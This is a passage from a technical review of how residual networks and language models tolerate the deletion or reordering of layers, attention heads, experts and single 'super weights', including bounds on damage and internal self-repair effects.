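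"Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation" proposes that if a is a feature's value after some block and A is its final value, a − A should average zero over many images. In a 50-layer ResNet run on 5,000 ImageNet images, the average was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread of a − A shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence, because a running total tends to get closer to its final value whatever the individual steps are doing.

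Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a reason for training to produce refinement. Treat the network's loss as a function of its running total h. If each block adds a small f(h), then to first order

final loss ≈ loss at h + Σ f(h) · (gradient of the loss at h)

where the sum runs over the remaining blocks. Training lowers the final loss, so it pushes each block's output to point against the gradient, which makes each block act like one small step of gradient descent on the activations. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between the two in four networks trained on CIFAR-10. Block outputs pointed against the gradient on average in every block, and most strongly in the later ones.

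They also found blocks that do much more than refine. In a network with a single convolution followed by ten blocks at one resolution, the first block changed the running total by up to twice the total's length. Deleting that block was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. In a standard 110-layer network, which has extra layers between stages to reshape the data, no single deletion was as harmful. So the later blocks mostly refine a representation that earlier layers have to build.

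In the last blocks of the 110-layer network, the corrections mostly affected images near the boundary between two categories. A significant share of these images went from wrong to right at the next block. Deleting a late block should therefore mostly cause errors on borderline images, and average accuracy would hardly change.

*Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* attributes the small steps to depth. If d blocks together move the input a fixed distance, each covers about 1/d of it, as when a numerical solver follows a curve in d steps. In measurements, the size of the blocks' outputs fell roughly as 1/d in deeper networks. Deleting a block skips a step, and the error at that point equals the deleted block's output. This explains why a deep network can lose a fixed number of blocks. It does not explain why ViT-L survived the loss of a third of its blocks when ViT-B did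 not, because a third of the blocks covers the same distance at any depth.

The refinement and ensemble accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. When every correction is small, the first-order terms dominate the expansion, so "many shallow networks added together" and "one estimate corrected many times" describe nearly the same sum. When corrections are large, as in the first blocks of some networks, neither description fits well, because the higher-order terms are not negligible and the blocks are building a representation more than refining one.

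Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that deleting a transformer layer should be safe if the running total, to which each layer adds its output, changes slowly, so that the layer's input and output are nearly the same. This condition matters because each layer's input depends on the earlier layers' outputs. If the layers were independent terms in a sum, removing a few might change little. Removing several consecutive layers requires more, because small changes in one direction add up: the input to the first layer removed must resemble the output of the last. They also predict that deleting earlier layers hurts more, because the disturbance passes through more layers.

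### An upper limit on the damage

That prediction can be made exact. Let x_l be the running total that enters block l in the full network, and let x̃_l be the same quantity after deleting block k. Assume that each later block f_l can amplify a difference in its input by at most a factor K_l, its Lipschitz constant:

|f_l(u) − f_l(v)| ≤ K_l · |u − v| for all inputs u and v

Just after the deletion, the two networks differ by exactly the missing output, f_k(x_k). At each later block the bypass carries the difference forward unchanged, and the block itself can add at most K_l times as much again:

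|x_{l+1} − x̃_{l+1}| ≤ (1 + K_l) · |x_l − x̃_l|

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the same factor, 1 + K, for a single residual block. Multiplying over all the later blocks gives the limit:

difference at the end ≤ |f_k(x_k)| × (1 + K_{k+1})(1 + K_{k+2}) … (1 + K_n)

If K is 0.05 in every block and 30 blocks follow the deleted one, the factor is 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3. If K is 0.2, it is about 237.

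The limit is higher for early blocks because more blocks come after them. In a 54-block network with K = 0.05, the factor is about 13 for the first block and exactly 1 for the last. Early blocks also tend to make larger changes, which raises the limit further. Deleting a late block with a large output can still be damaging.

In practice the limit is usually far above the real damage, because it assumes that every later block amplifies the difference by its full K and pushes it in the same direction. If each block's response were at right angles to the difference it received, the factor per block would be √(1 + K²). *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this factor in an illustration that it labels heuristic. For K = 0.2 and 30 blocks, it lowers the total factor from 237 to 1.8. If each response directly opposed the difference, the total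 would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001, and the difference would almost vanish. K alone therefore determines the total factor only to within about five orders of magnitude.

The limit also covers the whole running total, but the output depends on only part of it. *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) compared finite networks that scale each block by one over the depth with an infinitely deep and wide one. As the finite networks grow, their output error shrinks faster than the error in the running total, because the error reaches the output through only a few directions. The paper did not study deletions, but the same reasoning should apply to any disturbance spread over many directions.

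The limit is hard even to state for transformers because standard attention has no finite K if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) notes. K exists only for a restricted range of inputs, and even then the product grows with depth, as *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) points out. The formula is therefore useful for showing what the damage depends on, but not for certifying that a particular block is safe to delete.

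### Three reasons a deletion can look harmless

Deleting a block may be harmless because the block does little, because another block duplicates its work, or because a later block makes up for its absence. These cases look alike when blocks are deleted one at a time, but not when several are deleted together.

Suppose a network answers correctly whenever a certain score exceeds 0.5, and two blocks, A and then B, can add to that score. In the first row below, earlier blocks have already brought the score to 1, and A and B each add 0.01. In the second row, the score starts at 0, and A and B each add 1. In the third row, the score also starts at 0, A adds 1, and B adds whatever is needed to bring the score to 1.

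| Case | Full network | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do little | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| B duplicates A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any single deletion leaves the answer correct in all three cases. Deleting both leaves it correct in the first case but makes it wrong in the duplicate and backup cases. In those two cases, the damage from deleting both is therefore greater than the sum of the damage from each deletion alone.

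A measure finer than whether the answer changes, such as loss, can separate some of these cases. With duplicates, a single deletion halves the score but leaves the answer the same, so the loss would probably change. With a backup, the score stays exactly at 1, so the loss stays the same. The backup, B, is also easy to mistake for a block that does little, because it adds nothing when the full network runs. In terms of the upper limit, B cancels the disturbance left by deleting A. Researchers call this self-repair, and the later section on measurements inside the network covers real cases.

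Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the usual definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. By that test neither duplicate is a cause, since removing just one leaves the effect in place, and an experiment that removes one component at a time will systematically miss both. Mueller also shows that dependence is not always transitive. In his example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived had there been no boulder. Similarly, deleting A may leave the output unchanged even though A affects B and B affects the output.

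Deleting several blocks together can also do less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. DINOv2, for example, lost less accuracy without ten whole layers than without just ten attention blocks or just ten feed-forward blocks, although the cuts may not have hit the same layers. In a 54-block network, testing every block takes 54 deletions and testing every pair takes 1,431, but testing every combination would take 2⁵⁴. Blocks that are individually safe to delete may therefore not be safe to delete together.

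### Conditions for safe skipping in vision-language models

In *Skip-It?*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) try to derive conditions for skipping layers that an operator can check without measuring accuracy. They study vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and feed them to a language model with the text. They skip layers only for the image tokens, while the text tokens go through every layer. In "late entry", the image tokens join after the first few layers. In what they call early exit, the image tokens stop some layers before the end.

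They define redundancy in four ways:

- Geometric redundancy means that the states before and after a layer point in nearly the same direction on average. They measure this by cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.
- Proximal redundancy means that the distance is below a threshold for nearly all tokens.
- Functional redundancy means that the best possible prediction of the answer is nearly the same from either state.
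- Informational redundancy means that one state is almost fully determined by the other. They note that this means little for whole layers, since a layer's output is always determined by its input.

Their main theorem shows that geometric redundancy implies functional redundancy. Suppose the two states are scaled to length 1 and their average cosine distance is below ε/2. Suppose also that the best prediction of the answer from both states together changes by at most α times a change in the first state and β times a change in the second. Then the mean squared difference between the best prediction from the first state alone and the best prediction from the second alone is below 2(α² + β²)ε.

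The strength of this guarantee depends on α and β. A cosine distance of 0.025, typical of their early layers, corresponds to ε = 0.05 and a limit of 0.1(α² + β²). If the prediction is a set of probabilities over possible answers, the squared difference cannot exceed 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α² + β² reaches 20. Hartman and colleagues check their assumption by estimating the Lipschitz constants of the models' layers, which were below 25 in one model, and they call these values relatively small. But these constants do not measure how the best prediction varies with the state, as α and β do, so the check does not show that the limit is tight.

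The theorem also compares the best predictor for each state, and skipping a layer doesn't supply a new predictor. The remaining layers have to work with a state they were not trained on, which is the mismatch that healing repairs. A separate theorem on late entry addresses this. It assumes that each early layer changes the image tokens by at most ε, that leaving out the image changes each text update by at most δ, that each text layer amplifies differences by at most λ, and that the layers after the entry point L amplify them by at most μ. Then the error is at most

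μ · ((L − 1)ε + δ(λᴸ − 1)/(λ − 1))

This has the same weakness as the upper limit for a deleted block, because λ is raised to the power of the number of layers. With L = 8, the factor on δ is about 16 when λ = 1.2 and about six billion when λ = 25.

The experiments are more informative than the theorems. Hartman and colleagues measured the cosine distance between neighbouring layers for image tokens, and the share of tokens with a distance below 0.05, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They then measured accuracy with late entry at several layers. These are some of the results:

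| Model and questions | Entry layer | Cosine distance | Tokens below 0.05 | Accuracy, no skipping | Accuracy, late entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, general | 4 | 0.025 | 97% | 0.564 | 0.553 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, general | 8 | 0.073 | 27% | 0.564 | 0.370 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B, general | 8 | 0.066 | 27% | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, text and documents | 4 | 0.007 | 97% | 0.703 | 0.540 |
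| Qwen 2.5 VL, general | 4 | 0.032 | 92% | 0.823 | 0.587 |

The first two rows fit the theory well because accuracy holds where neighbouring states are close and collapses where they are not. However, the 13-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy even though its states were no longer close, while LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen lost 16 and 24 percentage points even though their states were close. Late entry also requires that the text tokens take little information from the image tokens in the skipped layers. But Hartman and colleagues found little attention from text to image in LLaVA-NeXT's early layers, so a failure of that condition does not obviously explain its loss.

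Stopping the image tokens early was much safer. They argue that this works as long as the text pays little attention to the image in the skipped layers, because the answer is text. On general questions, LLaVA 1.5 7B scored 0.582, 0.584 and 0.581 when its image tokens stopped at layers 20, 24 and 28, while the answer token's attention to the image fell by almost half between layers 20 and 28. The attention measure therefore did not identify a better stopping point among the three, all of which preserved the model's accuracy.

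## Deleting layers, heads, experts and single weights from language models

Researchers have repeated the deletion tests on language models, removing anything from several whole layers to a single weight without retraining afterwards. The damage depends much more on which part they remove than on its size.

### One layer at a time

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, ran Veit and colleagues' test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers and 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn and measured the loss on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the loss, much as single deletions had done in image transformers.

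Lad and colleagues ran a larger version on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers, using a million tokens from the Pile. In separate tests, they deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. To make the tests comparable, they kept the other layers in the same order. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, and deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5, so the only difference is whether layer 3 runs late or not at all.

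The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions when a layer was deleted or swapped, except at the first layer, where either change was catastrophic in all eight models. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept theirs.

A model without its first layer spreads its probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Later layers are trained to use the first layer's output, so without it they get almost no usable information about the current token. Lad and colleagues also say that the first layer depends only on the current token. This holds for the first feed-forward block in Pythia, which runs in parallel with attention and takes the bare embedding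 as input, but it can't be exactly true of the whole layer, because the attention block also uses earlier positions.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used this pattern of damage, along with measurements on 16 models from five families, to propose that a language model works in four stages.

Many tokens are only fragments of words, and the early layers first join them into words and names, a step called detokenization. Attention heads in these layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier fragments of a word to its last fragment. This pattern is absent when the last few tokens do not form a word.

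Lad and colleagues call the next stage feature engineering, in which the layers compute what the words mean in context. They trained a simple classifier on the states at each layer to judge whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still gives a very uncertain next-token prediction, so the model has information about meaning that it has not yet turned into a prediction.

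In the prediction ensembling stage, which starts at about the model's midpoint, many feed-forward neurons each raise the probability of particular tokens. These "prediction neurons" are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers on 32 neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers using groups of neurons did better than those using single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction, although they had the advantage of being trained for that one question.

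The last stage, residual sharpening, removes unlikely candidates. In the final layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber the prediction neurons, and the feed-forward blocks' outputs grow larger. When Lad and colleagues took a block of five layers from the second half of a model and ran it twice, the final prediction became more certain.

The deletion results support only part of this scheme. They separate a fragile start from a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. The border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies inside the robust middle, where deletions provide little evidence, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the classifiers and neuron counts.

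The swaps add some evidence for that border. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared what each block added to the running total before and after a swap. In the first half of the network, a feed-forward block that ran one place early added something close to what the block it displaced would have added. In the second half, a moved block added roughly what it had in its original place, which was nearly at right angles to its neighbours' contributions. Swaps therefore seem harmless in the first half because neighbouring blocks overlap in what they add, and in the second half because each block makes its own contribution almost regardless of its position.

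Lad, Lee and colleagues describe the scheme as a hypothesis in the published version of their study, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025). They warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### Changing the order of layers

The expansion used earlier for residual networks suggests why a swap costs less than a deletion. Take two neighbouring layers, f and g, whose outputs are small compared with the running total x. In the normal order, the result is approximately

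x + f(x) + g(x) + g′(x)f(x)

and in the swapped order it is approximately

x + f(x) + g(x) + f′(x)g(x)

Swapping two adjacent residual layers f and g keeps f(x) + g(x) in the output, so the output changes only by products of two small quantities. Deleting g removes g(x), and overwriting g with a copy of f is worse because it also counts f(x) twice.

Garcia gives a similar argument, and found for every model and pair of layers tested that swapping two layers changed the output no more than replacing one with a copy of the other. But two layers that can be swapped with little effect are not necessarily redundant. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, swapping layers 25 and 26 produced a KL divergence of only 0.001, yet deleting layer 25 raised perplexity by 9.2%. The two figures come from different texts, but that doesn't explain so large a gap.

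In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They kept the first and last few layers of the 32-layer version unchanged and altered all the layers between them. They scored each variant by its median chance-corrected retention across five tests. The table lists the variants from least to most harmful. The right-hand column shows what the M middle layers would add if their contributions were small enough that products of them could be ignored, where S is the sum of the layers' separate outputs.

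| What happens to the M middle layers | Approximate addition |
|---|---|
| Run all from the same input, average the results, repeat 3 times | 3S/M |
| Run in random order | S |
| Run in reverse order | S |
| Run all from the same input, average the results, once | S/M |
| Skip all of them | 0 |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | M times the centre layer's output |

The arithmetic explains most of this ranking. Reordering the layers keeps their whole sum and does less harm than skipping them, which loses it. Copying the centre layer adds the same correction many times, and Sun and colleagues found that the running total then drifted away from the states that later layers normally receive. They also found that the best number of repeats for the averaged layers rose roughly in proportion to M, as expected if averaging divides the sum by M. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why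 three repeats did slightly better than random order, or why random order did better than reverse order. Sun and colleagues suggest that random order leaves some layers in their trained sequence, while reversal leaves none.

They conclude that the middle layers represent information in the same way but perform different operations on it. Copying the centre layer was by far the most harmful change, whereas it would have been among the mildest if the layers were interchangeable.

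Skipping the same share of layers did similar damage to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, which has a similar design, behaved much like Llama 2. Pythia 6.9B tolerated these changes less well, especially reordering, although deleting any one layer after the first had barely hurt it. A network can evidently work well after losing a single layer and still be fragile under larger changes.

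### Removing several layers from newer models

Garcia's 2026 tests show how quickly the losses grow. They used 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and several methods of choosing which layers to remove. The table gives the rise in perplexity from removing the best and worst single layers tried, and from removing the best sets of three and five.

| Model | Best single layer | Worst single layer tried | Best three | Best five |
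|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | +2.5% | +73.9% | +10.2% | +45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | +9.2% | +24.1% | +28.3% | +57.2% |

Five layers are about 15% of either model, so deleting even a carefully chosen five raises perplexity considerably. The figures are somewhat noisy because the test text is short. With the best five deleted from Qwen3-8B, the 95% confidence interval for perplexity is 15.6 to 19.9, compared with 12.1 for the full model.

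Perplexity can rise sharply when the deleted layers are poorly chosen. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting layer 2 alone raised perplexity by 24% and deleting layer 3 alone raised it by 20%, but deleting layers 2, 3 and 5 together raised it by 490%. The method that chose those three looks for layers that change the residual stream least, but small changes near the start of a network can still matter a great deal.

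Removing more layers can do less damage. Deleting layers 1 and 2 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 423%, whereas deleting layers 1, 2 and 3 raised it by 112%. Layer 3 may have amplified the error caused by deleting layers 1 and 2. As with DINOv2, the effect of a cut depends on which parts of the network remain.

### Attention heads

Studies of smaller cuts began with attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig individually switched off each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, and four of those improved it. By removing the heads they estimated to be least important, they could cut about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and about 40% in BERT, a model for classifying and comparing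 text, with no noticeable loss in performance.

In 2019, Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard translation score that runs from 0 to 100. The model kept training while a penalty pushed heads to switch off, so the remaining ten could take over some of the work. The result is often quoted as evidence that most heads are useless, but it does not show how many heads the original model could have lost without this further training.

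### Experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, and an operator might hope to use fewer still. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested how far the number can be reduced in OLMoE, an open model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer. Its router normally picks eight experts for each token and gives each one a weight.

Engmann and colleagues removed one to seven of the eight active experts from a single layer, starting with the highest-weighted, and measured the change in next-token loss at 500 token positions. They tested layers 0, 1, 7, 8, 9 and 15. In the five tested layers up to layer 9, removing seven experts raised the mean loss by less than 0.083 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). This is a rise in perplexity of at most 8.7%, about the same as from deleting the layer that matters least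 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Layer 15, the last, was far more sensitive. Removing two experts there raised the mean loss by 0.155 nats, or 17% in perplexity, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, or 54%. Removing one expert at layer 15 also shifted the running total 41 times as far as removing one at layer 0. The size of the shift may explain only part of this sensitivity, because there is also no later layer to compensate for it.

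Losing the first layer ruined every model that Lad and colleagues tested, but they removed the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks at every position. The tolerance at layer 0 that Engmann and colleagues found was for a smaller cut. They left the attention and one expert running and cut only one position at a time, so the rest of the text went through the full network. A service that ran one expert instead of eight would make the cut at every position and probably in many layers, and the whole-layer results suggest that the losses would then compound.

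Engmann and colleagues also tested whether the statistics that pruning methods use to rank experts, such as how often the router picks them, how large their outputs are, or how much weight they receive on average, can identify the experts a model can spare. In three mixture-of-experts models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), they removed the highest-ranked active expert at 200 token positions per test, then restored it and removed the lowest-ranked. If a ranking is useful, the first removal should do more harm. None of the four statistics reliably passed this test at any of the five layers tried in each model.

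The only ranking that worked ordered experts by the router's weight for the current token, and it worked only at OLMoE's last layer. The router computes that weight as the model runs, so an operator can use it to skip experts during inference but not to choose which ones to delete from memory in advance.

Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning by these statistics has worked because almost any expert in the early layers can be removed safely, so a useless ranking appears to work as well as a useful one. But they confirmed this tolerance only in OLMoE, and pruning methods normally retrain the model afterwards, so their test does not show that the methods fail in practice.

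### Single weights

Removing some individual weights damages a model more than removing whole layers. Yu and colleagues (2025) reported that setting a handful of particular weights to zero, sometimes just one, raised a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude, and they named these "super weights". In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions.

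| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Random guessing scores about 25% on these questions, so three of the models lost essentially all their measurable ability. OLMo-1B chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 47,951 is close to that of a uniform guess.

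These weights sit in the last matrix of a feed-forward block, which converts the block's wide internal list of numbers back to the width of the running total. The weight in row r and column c controls how strongly internal value c affects channel r. A large weight multiplied by a large internal value produces an extreme number in a single channel, which the bypass carries to later layers. Researchers call such numbers massive activations.

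The same few weights produce the largest spikes whatever the text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in each. Nine weights did so in every sample, and the next most consistent weight did so in 63%.

Subramanian and colleagues then tested five more models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing two weights in each had no measurable effect, and they concluded that super weights are not universal. But they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues traced theirs from activation spikes. Size alone is a poor guide, since the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the five models have super weights elsewhere.

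### How a model can survive losing a layer but not a number

The contrast between deleting layers and deleting single weights is especially clear in Mistral-7B. Garcia removed three of its 32 layers, a total of more than 600 million weights, and perplexity rose by 24%. Subramanian and colleagues set one weight to zero, and the model then performed no better than chance.

The damage from a cut depends on how far it moves the running total from the states that later layers received during training. A typical middle layer adds a small correction, so deleting it leaves the total close to its usual value. A super weight helps produce a value far larger than those around it, and without that value later layers receive a state unlike any in training.

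Normalization can spread the damage to every channel. Before each block, most transformers divide all the channels of the running total by a measure of their overall size, such as their root mean square. In an invented example, the total has 4,096 channels, with one holding 1,000 and the rest about 1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so the ordinary channels reach the next block as values of about 0.06. If the large value disappears, the root mean square falls to about 1 and the ordinary channels arrive about 16 times as large. Subramanian and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

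The missing value need not carry any information about the text. The same weights produce the spikes in every sample, so later layers may depend on the large value as a constant. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who described massive activations in 2024, found that setting them to zero ruined a model but fixing them at their average values did almost no harm. In Li and Janson's terms, nearly all the damage is spoofing rather than deletion. An operator could therefore presumably skip the computation behind such a value, but only by storing the constant and using it instead.

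Deleting a layer that contains a super weight should therefore also be dangerous, because it removes the weight. Models survive the loss of many layers, but probably not the loss of those that create the massive activations. Qwen3-8B may be an example. Deleting its layer 6 raised perplexity by 74%, far more than deleting any other single layer Garcia tried. When Garcia overwrote layers with copies of their neighbours, three pairs gave a non-finite KL divergence, and two of them involved layer 6. Garcia did not look for super weights there, so this is only a guess.

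Large activations don't always make a layer indispensable. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two channels whose values vary far more than the others. In Pythia 6.9B, they found no crucial layer after the first. They did not delete layers from Pythia 12B, so it is unclear whether its layer 4 is an exception or whether later layers in the Pythia family depend less on such channels.

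### What averages over random text can hide

Most of these results are averages over ordinary text, and an average can stay low when a cut does serious harm in a few places. The 0.083-nat increase in OLMoE's loss could be a small increase at every position, or it could be no increase at 95% of positions and 1.66 nats at the other 5%, where the probability of the correct token would fall to about a fifth of its original value. If removing a head raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, the average rises by only 0.005 nats.

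When Garcia overwrote one of layers 4 and 6 in GPT-2-Medium with the other, the KL divergence on the worst prompt was about 24 times the mean, a wider gap than the sevenfold one described earlier.

Agreement on single tokens also overstates how similar longer outputs will be. If disagreements are independent, a cut model that matches the full network's top prediction 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of matching it on 20 tokens in a row. At 72% agreement, the chance is about 0.1%. Many disagreements are harmless, such as a choice between synonyms, but one wrong token in a calculation or a piece of code can make everything after it wrong. In the Llama 2 experiments, scores on mathematical word problems were among the fastest to decline. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the altered model set up the right sums but got the arithmetic wrong.

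Multiple-choice tests can understate damage. With its two super weights zeroed, OLMo-7B kept about 73% of its margin above guessing on ARC-Easy, even though its perplexity rose more than four-thousandfold. The test only measures which of four given answers the model assigns the highest probability, and a model can often still rank them when it can no longer write a sentence.

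## What measurements inside the network show

Deletion tests compare final outputs, so they cannot distinguish a block that does little from one whose removal a later block compensates for. To tell these cases apart, researchers record what every part of the network computes with and without the block.

### Tracing a missing part

The method works because the running total is a sum, so each block or head adds its own term to a token's logit, which researchers call its direct effect. The final normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole total, so they keep that number at its value from the intact network. The tracing then takes three steps:

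1. Run the intact network on a prompt, record every component's output, and compute its direct effect on one token, such as the network's top prediction.
2. Run the same prompt with one component's output replaced by zero, an average or a value borrowed from another prompt. Later components run normally on whatever they now receive.
3. Compute the direct effects again and subtract. A later component whose direct effect rose has offset some of the loss, and one whose direct effect fell has added to it.

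A component can also help indirectly, by supplying information that later components use. Removing it eliminates both its direct and indirect contributions, so one would expect the logit to fall by at least the direct effect.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit of the top prediction fell by less than the layer's direct effect.

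Replacing the attention block in layer 18 substantially raised the direct effect of the attention block in layer 20, while other attention blocks hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late feed-forward blocks, which lower the logit of the top prediction in the intact model, lowered it less once an attention block that had promoted it was gone.

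McGrath and colleagues measured the total response by adding up the changes in every later block's direct effect. At middle layers, the later blocks restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was roughly proportional to the loss, most consistently at layer 23, where the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. Almost all the response there came from feed-forward blocks. Early layers have almost no direct effect, but removing them still does great damage because later layers use their output.

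Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found "backup" heads in GPT-2-small in 2022, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They suspected that the heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so favors networks that keep spares. But Google DeepMind had trained the model McGrath and colleagues studied without any form of dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training updates sometimes break a component, which would favor spares in the same way.

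### Self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

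Most heads matter on only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across models of different sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. On some tokens it was close to zero, and on others it more than made up for the lost effect, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. The average repair is therefore a poor guide to whether a cut will be harmless on a particular prompt.

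### Where the repair comes from

Part of it requires no change in any later block. The final normalization divides the running total by a number proportional to its size. Write S for that number in the intact run and S′ for its value after a head is replaced. If nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually makes the total slightly smaller, so S/S′ is above 1 and everything left in the total is scaled up. In a hypothetical example, the correct token's logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

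Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later block can respond. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the total shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with values from another input, 99% with averages and always with zeros. They roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Cuts made for speed normally use zeros, so they should benefit from rescaling more than most laboratory tests do. But too much rescaling may be harmful, as the effect of removing a super weight suggests.

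McGrath and colleagues observed a second mechanism, in which late feed-forward blocks partly cancel the output of earlier components. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to a few neurons per prompt. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward block, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved differ between prompts, so there is no fixed set that an operator could protect.

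Their third explanation resembles the refinement account of residual networks. If many heads can do the same job, and each does it only when the running total shows that the job is unfinished, a later head will take over when an earlier one is missing. They note in support that the backup heads in GPT-2-small also copy names on ordinary text. The backups copied names when given the running total that the main name-copying heads normally read. But heads that continue a repeated pattern seem to have no such backups, so the explanation does not cover every kind of head.

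### Repair, or a brake coming off

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components credited with "repair" were opposing the lost signal all along, rather than switching on after a failure. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict.

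They then moved those neurons' values by degrees. At a dose λ of 1 the neurons kept their normal values, at −1 they took their values from the opposite statement, and at 0 they sat halfway. A spare that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, then jump. A component that always opposes the signal in fixed proportion would follow a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

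Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of the component's range. On the name task in GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the line, all with negative slopes.

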